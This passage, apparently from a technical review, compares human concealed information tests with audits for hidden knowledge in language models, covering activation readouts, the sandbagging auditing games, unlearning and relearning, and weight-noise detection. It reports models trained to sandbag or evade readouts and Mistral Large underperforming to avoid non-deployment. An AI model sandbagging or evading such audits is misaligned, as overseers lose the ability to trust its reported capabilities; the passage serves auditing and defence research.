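Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that improving and evaluating methods that read activations has become more urgent, partly because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another program to read.

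### Checking a candidate against decoys

A hidden fact is often a specific detail, such as a word or a name, which is where these descriptions are least reliable. An auditor can use them to propose candidates and then check each candidate with a recognition test. Suppose the descriptions of the word-game model's activations mention jewellery, precious metals and, at several tokens, gold. The auditor can proceed like this:

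1. Write a question such as "Which word is the secret word in this game?"
2. Offer "gold" among decoys that fit the same hints, such as "silver", "platinum", "copper" and "bronze".
3. Put the question to fresh copies of the model with the options in different orders, and use the activation readout to see which one stands out.
4. Repeat the test on the version of the model from before the secret training.

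The last step matters because "gold" may stand out just for being a more common word than "platinum". If it stands out only in the later version, the training is probably the reason. If none of the five words stands out, the secret may still be a word outside the list, such as "moon".

The auditor also has to allow for the number of candidates. A wrong candidate has a 1 in 5 chance of beating four equally attractive decoys. If the open-ended search proposes 20 wrong candidates, there is a 99% chance that at least one beats its decoys. Requiring a candidate to win against five different sets of decoys would bring this below 1% if the results were independent. But they may not be, since a word that is attractive for some irrelevant reason could win against every set. Comparing the results with those from the earlier version of the model can reveal this problem.

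The check is also weaker if it reuses the activations that suggested the candidate, because the same unusual activation could lead one tool to write "gold" and the readout to favour it. The auditor should test the candidate on new prompts, and preferably also look for evidence in the model's behaviour, such as whether its hints fit gold better than silver.

Dingeto comes closest to this procedure in an experiment that used trivia questions without answer options. To get candidate answers, Dingeto sampled the model both while it was concealing its knowledge and under conditions that elicited that knowledge. Dingeto then put each distinct answer after the question in a short text, and the readout scored the activation at the answer's last token.

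With a model trained to conceal its answers, the readout picked the correct candidate 74% of the time. A method that used only the wording of the question and the candidates was right 68% of the time, so most of the readout's success doesn't require access to the model. The readout's advantage over that method was larger with an honest model, on questions where the model had produced both right and wrong answers. The readout was right on 71% of these, compared with 54% from the wording alone, 56% from the model's consistency across samples, and 42% by chance.

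Dingeto also tried to tell concealed knowledge from ignorance. The gap between the highest-scoring candidate and the model's answer did not work well, because a list built from the model's own answers always contains something the model seems to recognise. Dingeto instead used the highest score alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.776, about 0.12 higher than a detector based on behaviour. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off that flags 5% of ignorant answers would still miss about seven in ten concealed ones. Dingeto tested this detector on only one model and only with factual questions.

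Finding candidate answers would also be harder in a real audit. Dingeto used a trigger to get honest answers for the list. An auditor without that trigger has to rely on accidental leaks in the model's output or on descriptions of its activations, and the correct answer may never appear in either.

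## Scoring the test and checking it on blind cases

An examiner can calculate how often a concealed information test would accuse an innocent person by luck. With five questions of five equally plausible items, the chance that an innocent person responds most strongly to the critical item every time is:

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^5 = 0.00032$$

That is a chance of 1 in 3,125. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *Effects of questions' repetition and variation* points out that the chance depends only on the number of questions and options, provided that no details have leaked. A conventional polygraph examiner has no such figure, because nobody can calculate how strongly an innocent person will react to an accusation.

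Requiring five out of five would clear many guilty people, since a thief may have forgotten one of the details. Examiners therefore use scoring systems that tolerate some misses.

### Lykken's points

Lykken's system gives two points for each question where the critical item draws the strongest response and one point where it draws the second strongest. Suppose a suspect faces six questions of five items each. The response to the critical item ranks first in three questions, second in two and fourth in one, so the score is 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8 out of 12.

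For an innocent person, the critical item is equally likely to take any of the five ranks. Six questions therefore have $5^6$ = 15,625 equally likely combinations of ranks, and expanding this expression counts how many of them give each score:

$$(3 + x + x^2)^6$$

The 3 stands for the three ranks that score 0, $x$ for second place and $x^2$ for first. The coefficient of $x^8$ is 330, so 330 combinations score exactly 8. Another 110 score 9, 33 score 10, 6 score 11 and 1 scores 12. In total, 480 of the 15,625 combinations score at least 8, so an innocent person would score that high about 3% of the time.

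Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer (2002), in *Trial by Polygraph*, describe Lykken's cut-off of more than half the maximum as the most widely used. It is much stricter with more questions:

| Questions of five items | Lowest "guilty" score | Innocent people who reach it by luck |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 10.1% |
| 6 | 7 of 12 | 7.7% |
| 12 | 13 of 24 | 3.4% |

Celniak and colleagues used the four-question version, so luck alone could explain the two false positives among their 17 innocent participants. Raising the cut-off to 6 would have reduced the expected false-positive rate to under 4%, though the test might have missed more guilty participants.

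### Averaging standardised responses

Lykken's system does not account for how far the strongest response exceeds the others. Suppose the decoys in one question draw responses of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the critical item draws 8. In another question, the decoys all draw 2 and the critical item draws 7. Both questions earn two points, although the second result is more striking.

A z-score keeps some of that information. The examiner takes the response to the critical item, subtracts the average of all five responses, and divides by their standard deviation:

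$$z = \frac{x_c - \bar{x}}{s}$$

In the first question, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so $z$ = 1.41. In the second, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so $z$ = 2. The examiner then averages the z-scores over all the questions. For an innocent person, the average over $n$ questions varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. An average of 0.8 over six questions is therefore 1.96 standard deviations above zero. An innocent person would score that high by chance about 2.5% of the time.

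Z-scores also lose the absolute size of the response, because they divide by the spread. If the response had been 2 to each decoy and 3 to the critical item, $z$ would again be exactly 2, so a barely visible change can count as much as a large one. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's version is less prone to this because it standardises each response against a block of four questions instead of one.

Z-scores also let an examiner combine measures with different units, such as sweating and heart rate. The examiner reverses the sign for measures that normally fall, then averages them all. But averaging can miss a suspect who responds on only one measure, as Matsuda and colleagues noted in 2012. If breathing gives a z-score of 1.6 and three other measures give zero, the average is only 0.4. Weighting the measures by their past accuracy helps on average, but the weights have to come from many earlier cases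 where the truth is known.

Another approach is to calculate for each measure how often luck would produce a result at least as strong (its p-value), and then combine the p-values. Wang, van der Mijn and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal detection of concealed information in rapid serial visual presentation*, did this for brain activity and pupil size with Fisher's method, which multiplies them. For two measures with product $P$, the combined p-value is:

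$$p = P(1 - \ln P)$$

Two p-values of 0.05 give $P$ = 0.0025 and a combined p-value of 0.017. The formula assumes that the measures are independent, but a cough can disturb both at once. If the second measure only repeats the first, the correct combined p-value is still 0.05. Wang and colleagues found that combining measures did not substantially improve detection overall, although it compensated for some weaknesses of the individual measures.

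### What a poor decoy does to the odds

The figure of 1 in 3,125 assumes that an innocent person is equally likely to respond most to each item in a question. It also assumes independence, meaning that a hit on one question does not make a hit on the next more likely.

Poor decoys can make both assumptions false. Suppose that in a violent crime case, the true detail sounds more violent than the decoys in all five questions. Suppose also that one innocent person in ten is squeamish and always responds most to the most violent item, while the other nine respond at random. On any one question, the critical item then draws the strongest response from 28% of innocent people. An examiner who knew this rate but still assumed the questions were independent would calculate that only 0.17% of innocent people get five hits. The actual figure is about 10%, because every squeamish person gets all five.

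Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recommend having outsiders guess the answers and also measuring their bodily responses, in case an item excites them for a reason the examiner hasn't thought of. A small pilot could still miss an item that disturbs only one person in ten.

Random draws like those for the bridge inspection report avoid the problem. With them, the number of hits from a model that never saw the report follows the calculated odds exactly, no matter how unequal the options are.

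### One verdict or several

Researchers disagree about whether an examiner should combine the questions at all. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad argue for combining them, and their 2002 experiment shows what several different questions can add. They tested 108 students on facts from the students' own lives, such as a parent's name. Some students got one question twelve times, some got four questions three times each, and some got twelve different questions. For the "innocent" students, none of the options was true. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

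| Questions | Skin conductance | Breathing | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One, asked twelve times | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Four, asked three times each | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Twelve, asked once each | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Lykken suggested to them that a culprit who never noticed one detail can still react to the others. That is a good reason to use several questions in a real case, but it can't explain this result, because students know their mother's name. Fading skin responses may partly explain it. Varying the questions did not improve detection from breathing. Elaad and Ben-Shakhar, in *Effects of item repetitions and variations*, had earlier found that one repeated question worked about as well as several in two mock-crime experiments. With only 12 innocent students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the 2003 analysis of 80 studies also favoured more questions.

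Japanese examiners keep the verdicts separate, partly because a single total would hide clues to a suspect's role in the crime. Another reason, according to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019), is that examiners sometimes can't find enough unpublicised details to combine. They therefore often use searching tests, which can't contribute to a total because the examiner doesn't know which item is critical.

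Giving a separate verdict on each question increases the risk of a false alarm. If each verdict has a 5% false positive rate, an innocent person who faces six questions has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

An examiner can use both practices. The total, compared with a cut-off chosen in advance, is better evidence of whether the suspect knows about the crime. The individual results can then suggest what to investigate next.

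### Applying this to a model

An examiner can rank a readout's scores for the options as Lykken ranked skin responses, although AI researchers usually just count how often the correct option comes first. With 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average and gets 33 or more right less than 5% of the time. But the baselines Dingeto measured for unknown items were all above 25%. If the baseline is 35%, the examiner should require 44 right to stay under the same 5% limit.

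The 100 questions have to be different. Suppose an examiner writes 25 questions and asks each four times, rotating the options so that the correct one appears in every position. Rotation cancels any preference for a position, but the four versions share the same decoys, so they may all be hits or all be misses. In that case, 33 hits out of 100 would be about as strong evidence as 8 out of 25, which a guesser reaches 27% of the time. The examiner should average each option's score over the rotations and count each question once.

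The examiner must also fit the readout on different questions from those used to test it. Let $\delta_q$ be the difference between the correct option's activation and the decoys' average on question $q$. Dingeto's direction $w$ is the average of these differences over the set of fitting questions $K$. If the examiner then tests it on one of those same questions, the correct option's lead over the average decoy is:

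$$\langle \delta_q, w \rangle = \frac{1}{|K|}\left(\lVert \delta_q \rVert^2 + \sum_{r \neq q} \langle \delta_q, \delta_r \rangle\right)$$

The first term is a squared length, so it is always positive. It raises the correct option's score even if the questions have nothing in common and the readout would be useless on a new question.

Dingeto had to retract a result because of this error. One model in the study had learned to evade the readout, but a direction fitted and tested on the same questions still seemed to identify 68% of the concealed answers. On questions not used for fitting, it identified 37%, roughly the baseline for unknown items. Dingeto saw this inflation only in that model, whose training had made the activations for the different options nearly alike.

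Searching for the best layer also raises the risk of a false positive. Gemma 2 9B has 43 layers to choose from. If an examiner tests each one at the 5% level, and the layers are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one looks significant in a model without the hidden knowledge. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but no simple formula gives it.

A permutation test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the real one. The examiner labels options as "correct" at random, repeats the whole search over layers, and records the best accuracy. The examiner does this perhaps a thousand times and counts how often the best random result equals or exceeds the real one. Dingeto used this test and also re-estimated the main results by choosing the layer on some questions and measuring accuracy on others. For a model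 that had undergone unlearning, the re-estimate lowered the readout's accuracy from 39% to 30%.

### Examiners who don't know the answer

Correct statistics don't help if the examiner's expectations influence the scoring. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues warn that a polygraph examiner who knows the case may phrase questions or read the charts to fit it. They recommend using an examiner who knows neither the suspect nor the critical items, and having a computer score the responses.

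In 2019, Matsuda and colleagues described a blind check of the Japanese method, which relies mainly on visual inspection. Thirty-six examiners judged recordings from 152 people, 80 of whom had stolen a ring in a mock crime. They called 20% of cases inconclusive. Among the rest, they identified 86% of the guilty and 94.5% of the innocent.

A simple formula did just as well on the same recordings. It averaged the standardised difference between responses to the critical item and the decoys across four bodily measures. An average above 0.3 counted as recognition, one below 0.1 counted as no recognition, and anything in between was left undecided. Matsuda and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same 152 people, so the thresholds still need testing on others. For a searching test, they suggest a threshold of 0.6 because the examiner picks the largest of five results.

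### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the closest equivalent for sandbagging. In that exercise, Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for two sandbaggers among five models. Cedar imitated a smaller model on most tasks, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team gave two of the normal models odd habits to mislead the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages while reasoning. The third normal model, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

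The auditors could compare each suspect with one small model they knew to be honest, but not with the other suspects. To win, they had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each normal model at most 50%. A referee also had to find their evidence clear.

The researchers tried ten methods in all, some of them only after the auditors had learned the answers:

| Method | Tried blind? | Result |
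|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Yes | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms about normal models |
| Prompting for better performance | Yes | Helped some normal models more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Mostly afterwards | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than normal models |
| Readout for deception | Yes | Detected Cedar but not Oak, and double negatives set it off |
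| Readout for sandbagging | No | About as useful as the deception readout |
| Adding noise to the weights | No | Best scores rose 9% on average where models sandbagged and 4% where they didn't, too inconsistently to rely on |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Found some suspicious features, but also one in an honest model |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Yes | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some normal models |
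| Training on a different task | Yes | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Yes | Improved neither sandbagger |

Training on a single example was the most useful method. It raised the auditors' probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's accuracy on them by about 35 percentage points. It also raised the score of Baobab, a normal model, by 10 points on hard science questions, so the auditors remained suspicious of it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it can also improve normal models.

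Expectations can mislead an audit. The auditors gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging because they expected a model that looked larger to be more capable. Apart from the useless layers, Yew was identical to the honest model they had for comparison. An automated transcript reader made a similar mistake about Baobab when it flagged the model's 49.9% accuracy as suspicious, partly because it was so close to half.

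Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to measure any method's accuracy. A method that wrongly flags normal models half the time would still clear all three normal models in this set one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that a method's false positive rate is below 5%, an examiner would need to test about 59 models without the hidden knowledge and get no false alarms.

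None of the ten methods compared a correct option with decoys, so the games don't show how well a recognition test would do. In a blind trial of such a test, someone other than the examiner would have to prepare the models, some with the knowledge and some without, and the examiner would have to fix the cut-off before seeing any scores. The questions would also need definite answers, which rules out tasks like Oak's hacking challenges.

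### Wording the finding

A recognition test supports a conclusion about knowledge, and the examiner's report should limit itself to that. Celniak and colleagues' polygraph examiner, for example, used the verdict "Recognition Indicated". Japanese courts considering such a result ask whether the defendant could have heard the tested detail from someone, guessed it, or had a personal reason to react to it. The report should therefore describe the checks for those possibilities.

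Ben-Shakhar and colleagues describe an Israeli murder case in which the suspect responded more strongly to a false detail, a rag in the victim's mouth, than to the true one, a rope around the neck. The examiner wrote that this result did not indicate that the suspect had committed the act, but the test had not measured whether he did. A more accurate report would have said that he did not respond most strongly to the true method on the one question asked.

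For a model, the equivalent mistake is to report that it is "lying" or "sandbagging" because the correct options stand out. Those words also make a claim about why it gave a wrong answer. Here is how a developer could report a test on the invented bridge inspection report after unlearning, with invented results:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items | 20 questions about different details, with five options each and a random draw for each critical item |
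| Chance rate | 1 in 5 per question, or 4 of 20 on average |
| Cut-off | 9 of 20, fixed in advance; luck reaches it 1% of the time |
| Procedure | Readout and layer chosen on separate general-knowledge questions; options rotated; each question counted once; examiner unaware of which model was which |
| Control: model before unlearning | 19 of 20 |
| Control: similar model that never saw the report | 5 of 20 |
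| Control: tested model on new general-knowledge questions it can answer | 17 of 20 |
| Score | 11 of 20; luck reaches it about 0.06% of the time |
| Conclusion | The model retains information from the inspection report |
| Not tested | Whether it can state the details without seeing options, whether it withholds them on purpose, and whether it intends to deceive anyone |

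## What a silent result means: erased, never learned or missed

A suspect who reacts no more to the envelope than to the stapler may be innocent. He may also be a thief who never noticed the detail, has forgotten it, or has skin that barely responds to anything. About one in four people had such unresponsive skin in the study that Matsuda and colleagues cite. More questions can make up for a forgotten detail, but they don't help with someone whose skin is unresponsive, because he will show nothing on any of them.

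### Checking that the test can work

Silence means more if the examiner has shown that the same test can get a response from the same person. Scientists call this a positive control, and the Japanese pretest with a numbered card is one. If the suspect reacts to his number but not to the envelope, unresponsive skin doesn't explain his silence. If he reacts to neither, the examiner has learned nothing about whether he recognizes the envelope.

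A suspect who passes the card pretest may still have missed or forgotten the detail from the crime. The examiner had him memorise the card's number minutes earlier, whereas a burglar may have glanced at the envelope three months ago.

The pretest can also help the examiner choose what to measure. Ogata (2026), in *Pre-Test Physiological Index Selection in the Concealed Information Test*, recorded skin conductance, breathing speed and heart rate from 46 students during a card test and a mock theft. Using only the measure that had responded best in the card test gave a larger average gap between responses to critical items and decoys than combining measures did. But the differences were modest, and Ogata did not compare how many people each approach would classify correctly. A single short pretest could also favour a measure that responded by chance.

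### What unlearning does to the readout

For a language model, a silent result matters most after unlearning, because the developer is hoping for one. Dingeto tested two unlearning methods that work differently.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations. The developer picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model to make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous text}}\left[\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other text}}\left[\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2\right]$$

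Here $h$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer, and $h_0$ is the original model's activation for the same text. The first term pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards one meaningless point, whose distance from zero depends on $c$. The second term keeps the activations for all other text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) targets a model's outputs. The developer supplies examples of unwanted answers, and training makes them less probable than they were in the original model. NPO is a milder form of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting chosen text.

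After RMU, the readout's accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from 85% to 39% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 49%), close to the unknown-item baseline of 35%. The interval is wide enough to allow some remaining knowledge. If the readout finds 85% of the answers a model recognises and 35% of the rest, a score at the upper limit of 49% would mean that the model still recognises about 28% of the answers. Dingeto's stricter re-estimate of 30% makes remaining knowledge less likely. A positive control in the same analysis scored 75%, so Dingeto concludes that the readout was working and there was nothing for it to detect.

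In another run, Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity. Recognition in that subject fell to 34%, below its baseline of 42%. Biology fell from 91% to 68% and chemistry from 76% to 51%. Both stayed readable, which shows that the readout still worked on the unlearned model. But the drops also show that RMU damaged subjects it was supposed to leave alone.

Dingeto then tried models that other people had unlearned, using biology questions:

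| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 91% | 51% |

The two Qwen results are at that model's 35% baseline. Dingeto calls the last result a partial drop, and the Zephyr score after RMU also looks like a partial drop, since no baseline in the prompted-concealment experiments was above 40%. These outside models had also lost knowledge they were meant to keep, so they are weaker evidence that unlearning can be selective.

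By contrast, the readout was still 90% accurate on the circuit-broken model, even though circuit breaking also disturbs activations. One possible reason is that RMU pulls the activations for all four options towards the same point, which shrinks the differences the readout measures. Circuit breaking pushes activations away from their old values but not towards a common point, so the options may remain distinct. If this is right, RMU would produce a silent result whether or not the weights still contained the facts.

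### Retraining brings many answers back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a demanding standard for removal. For example, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ measures how much information one gives about the other.

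Nobody can calculate how much information about a fact remains in a large model after unlearning, so researchers tested for it by retraining. They collected facts for which knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

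Most of the knowledge was still there, but that ratio overstates a little how much the retraining recovered, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which restores 81% of its lead over guessing.

Two controls make the result convincing. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model on some of them. The model had no earlier training on these people, and it reached at most 31% accuracy on the rest, so learning some birth years barely helps with others. They also built a model whose knowledge was certainly hidden, by teaching birthdays to the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to suppress them. Its accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining restored it to 83%.

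The invented birthdays were also an exception. The researchers taught them to a model, then tried to make it unlearn them with either a version of gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. After retraining, accuracy was less than 35% of the original model's, not far above chance. Facts added by further training may be easier to remove. A developer who tests an unlearning method on the invented bridge inspection report could therefore overestimate how well it will work on virology that the model learned in its original training.

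Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found a silent readout and recoverable knowledge in the same model. They took a public version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, and trained two others for comparison, one with NPO and one to refuse dangerous questions. The original model answered 64% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. These are the scores of the other three:

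| Method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asking normally | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| Adding a specially optimised string before the question | 54% | 46% | 49% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 65% | 45% | 51% |
| Retraining on five examples of the unlearned material | 62% | 47% | 57% |

The logit lens found almost nothing in the model unlearned with RMU. Yet training that model on five examples, too few to teach it the answers to the test's 1,273 questions, returned it nearly to its original score. Training it on ten examples from text that the unlearning was meant to preserve worked almost as well, raising its score to 62%. NPO, another unlearning method, resisted every method better than RMU did, except the logit lens.

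Under Dingeto's definition, no prompt can bring back erased knowledge. The optimised string restored much of the RMU model's accuracy without changing its weights, so by that definition the knowledge was hidden rather than erased. Ordinary prompts had failed, and finding the string required access to the model's internals. This makes the definition awkward to apply, because whether an examiner calls knowledge "erased" can depend on how thoroughly someone has searched for a trigger.

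### What the retraining text needs to contain

The retraining text doesn't have to contain the missing answer. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn Harry Potter and then asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. It answered "Emily". After retraining on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it gave her name. Such retraining recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been more extensive.

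When retraining brings back knowledge a model was made to forget, the sentence form of the retraining text seems to matter more than its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made models forget the names of invented authors. They then retrained some models on other questions about the same authors, and some on questions asking for the names of different authors. In one comparison, the first set of questions brought back none of the forgotten names, even though it included them, while the second set brought names back after a few training steps. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the characters.

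An examiner who retrains a model to look for hidden knowledge should word the training questions like the test questions. If a model retrained on a virology textbook did no better on the test, that would be only weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

### Why a readout and retraining can disagree

The readout measures what a model represents while it processes a question, whereas retraining tests what its weights can still support after a small change. RMU can leave the facts in the weights while disrupting the activations the model would need to use them. In that case, the readout correctly shows no recognition, but a little retraining removes the disruption. Deeb and Roger note that readouts do badly on RMU models that can still reveal what they know when given a suitable prompt.

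Which of the two methods is more useful therefore depends on how people can access the model. If users can only send it text, a silent readout gives some reassurance that ordinary questions won't produce the answer. If anyone can download the weights, retraining is the more relevant test.

The usual positive control is a set of questions on another subject that the model still answers correctly. This shows that training hasn't ruined the readout in general, but the unlearning method RMU disrupts activations mainly on the unlearned subject, so the readout could still fail there. A stricter control would put an invented fact about a virus in the prompt and then ask about it. If the readout can't identify an answer given in the prompt, its failure to identify answers to other virology questions is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

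### Does slow relearning prove absence?

If a model regains an answer after five examples, it almost certainly had the knowledge already. A model that never learned the subject should need far more training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text before training, and the resulting models resisted retraining ten times as well as models unlearned with RMU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models trained without hazardous biology, which withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens.

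Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained models on text with most of the medical documents removed, and periodically interrupted training to make the models worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to match a model trained on everything. A model trained on the filtered text without those interruptions needed 0.10 million. The first model needed about twenty times as much retraining, though both had seen little medical text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an even simpler way to slow relearning without removing knowledge. Rescaling some of a model's weights makes it learn more slowly but leaves its outputs exactly the same.

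Sometimes retraining recovers nothing because the model or the method is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while some versions that regained little had also lost their general abilities. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with one common algorithm recovered nothing from any model, even models that other settings could restore. The examiner should run the same retraining on a model known to be hiding something before interpreting a failure.

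Unlearning may also be getting better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces a method that led to markedly lower accuracy on cybersecurity questions after the kind of retraining Deeb and Roger used. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports one case in which a model seemed to forget irreversibly but otherwise still worked.

### Adding noise to the weights

Retraining needs correct examples, which can teach a model as well as reveal what it already knows. In the auditing games, the password that unlocked the abilities of Oak, a sandbagging model, raised its score by only 13 percentage points, while one worked example raised it much more. Random noise avoids this problem because it contains no answers.

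Tice and colleagues added noise to a model's weights at 100 strengths, repeated this with five random patterns, and divided the model's best score by its score without noise. Noise does little to improve an honest model's score, but it may disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it destroys the ability. The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't been trained on.

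The method also worked when nobody had told the model to fail. After Mistral Large came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths, it got only 67% of 30 questions right. With certain noise patterns, it got all 30 right.

Noise typically doubled the scores of models prompted to underperform, but the best scores of the models that Taylor and colleagues had trained to sandbag rose by less than a tenth on average. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the improvement by luck, so an examiner should compare it with the improvement of an honest model on the same questions. A large improvement is good evidence of hidden ability, but the lack of one is little evidence against it. Tice and colleagues tested sandbagging models, not unlearned ones, so it isn't clear how often noise would undo RMU.

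### Combining the evidence

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to a set of questions. An examiner can combine the readout with a positive control, an earlier version of the model, and a second method such as noise or brief retraining:

| Readout | Positive control | Earlier version | Noise or retraining | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above baseline | Works | Knew the answers | Not needed | The model still recognises the answers but doesn't give them |
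| At baseline | Fails | Knew the answers | No improvement | None, because the readout may not work on this model |
| At baseline | Works | Knew the answers | Restores them | The weights still support the knowledge |
| At baseline | Works | Knew the answers | No improvement | Erased, or hidden from both methods |
| At baseline | Works | Didn't know them | No improvement | Probably never learned |
| At baseline | Works | Unavailable | No improvement | Erased, never learned, or hidden from both methods |

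If adding noise or retraining doesn't improve a model's performance, that is evidence of missing knowledge only if the same method has worked on a model with hidden knowledge. Retraining should count as restoring knowledge only if the gain is much larger than in a similar model that never learned the subject.

A score between the baseline and full recognition, like Zephyr's 46% and 51%, needs a closer look at individual questions. The model may recognise some answers clearly and have lost the rest, or it may recognise all of them faintly.

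Dingeto acknowledges that the readout can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because it is silent in both cases. Testing an earlier version of the model can settle which it is, but an outside auditor may not have one. Even with an earlier version, no test in the table can distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge hidden too well for the methods used, for example because someone trained the model to evade the readout. Deeb and Roger describe how knowledge could stay hidden without any evasion. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

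A developer about to publish a model's weights should treat a result of "erased, or hidden from both methods" as unresolved. Anyone who downloads the model can try a method the developer didn't, and the developer can't take the weights back.

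## When the subject resists the test

A suspect who recognises the envelope can try to spoil the test. Psychologists call any attempt to do this a countermeasure. The examiner looks for a gap between the response to the critical item and the responses to the decoys, so the suspect can try to react less to the critical item or more to the decoys. Reacting more is easier, because sweating is hard to hold back but easy to provoke. Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures work best when people make themselves react to the decoys, for instance by biting their tongue or recalling an exciting memory. Recalling a memory is harder to detect than biting the tongue because the examiner can't see it.

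Suppose each of the four decoys in a question draws a response of 2 and the critical item draws 7. The critical item ranks first, so it earns two of Lykken's points, and its z-score is 2. If the suspect raises the response to two of the decoys to 8, the critical item drops to third place and earns no points. Its z-score falls to 0.57, which is still above zero because the other two decoys are still low. If this happened on all six questions of a test, Lykken's points would give no evidence of recognition. The average z-score would give weak evidence, because only about 8% of innocent people would match it by chance.

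### How well each measure holds up

In two experiments on mental countermeasures, skin conductance became significantly worse at detecting guilty people, but breathing was unaffected. This fits the theory that breathing mainly reflects the effort to stay calm, because recalling an exciting memory makes a decoy more significant but gives the suspect nothing to suppress. Two experiments aren't enough to confirm the theory.

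Measuring the brain directly does not by itself protect a test from countermeasures. Ben-Shakhar cites an experiment with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, in which countermeasures cut accuracy from 100% to 33%. Early P300 tests were vulnerable too. In a 2004 experiment listed by Knappe and colleagues, the test detected 82% of guilty participants in the first week and 18% in the second, when they used countermeasures.

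People can also control where they look. In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) divided 75 psychology students into three groups. One group stole an envelope of cheques from a professor's office and was told to avoid detection. Another learned the details of the theft from a newspaper article and had no reason to hide them. The third read an article without those details. Everyone then looked at sets of four pictures, for five seconds each, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

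Programs that classified people by their gaze distinguished informed readers from uninformed ones with up to 92% accuracy. They distinguished thieves from uninformed readers with only 48% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody had taught the thieves how to hide their knowledge. The researchers didn't ask them what they had done during the test, so some may have lost interest, which could produce the same result. The informed readers may also have been unusually easy to detect. The instructions said that only one picture correctly completed a sentence such as "From the professor's office, I stole", and a cooperative reader would naturally look at the answer.

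Celniak and colleagues' eye-tracking test was much more accurate, possibly because it repeated each question and also measured pupil size, which is hard to control on purpose. Milosavljević and colleagues couldn't use pupil size because the lighting in their laboratory varied. They recommend giving people a task that forces them to attend to the pictures, and separately analysing the first few hundred milliseconds, when people haven't yet had time to look away deliberately.

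### Defences

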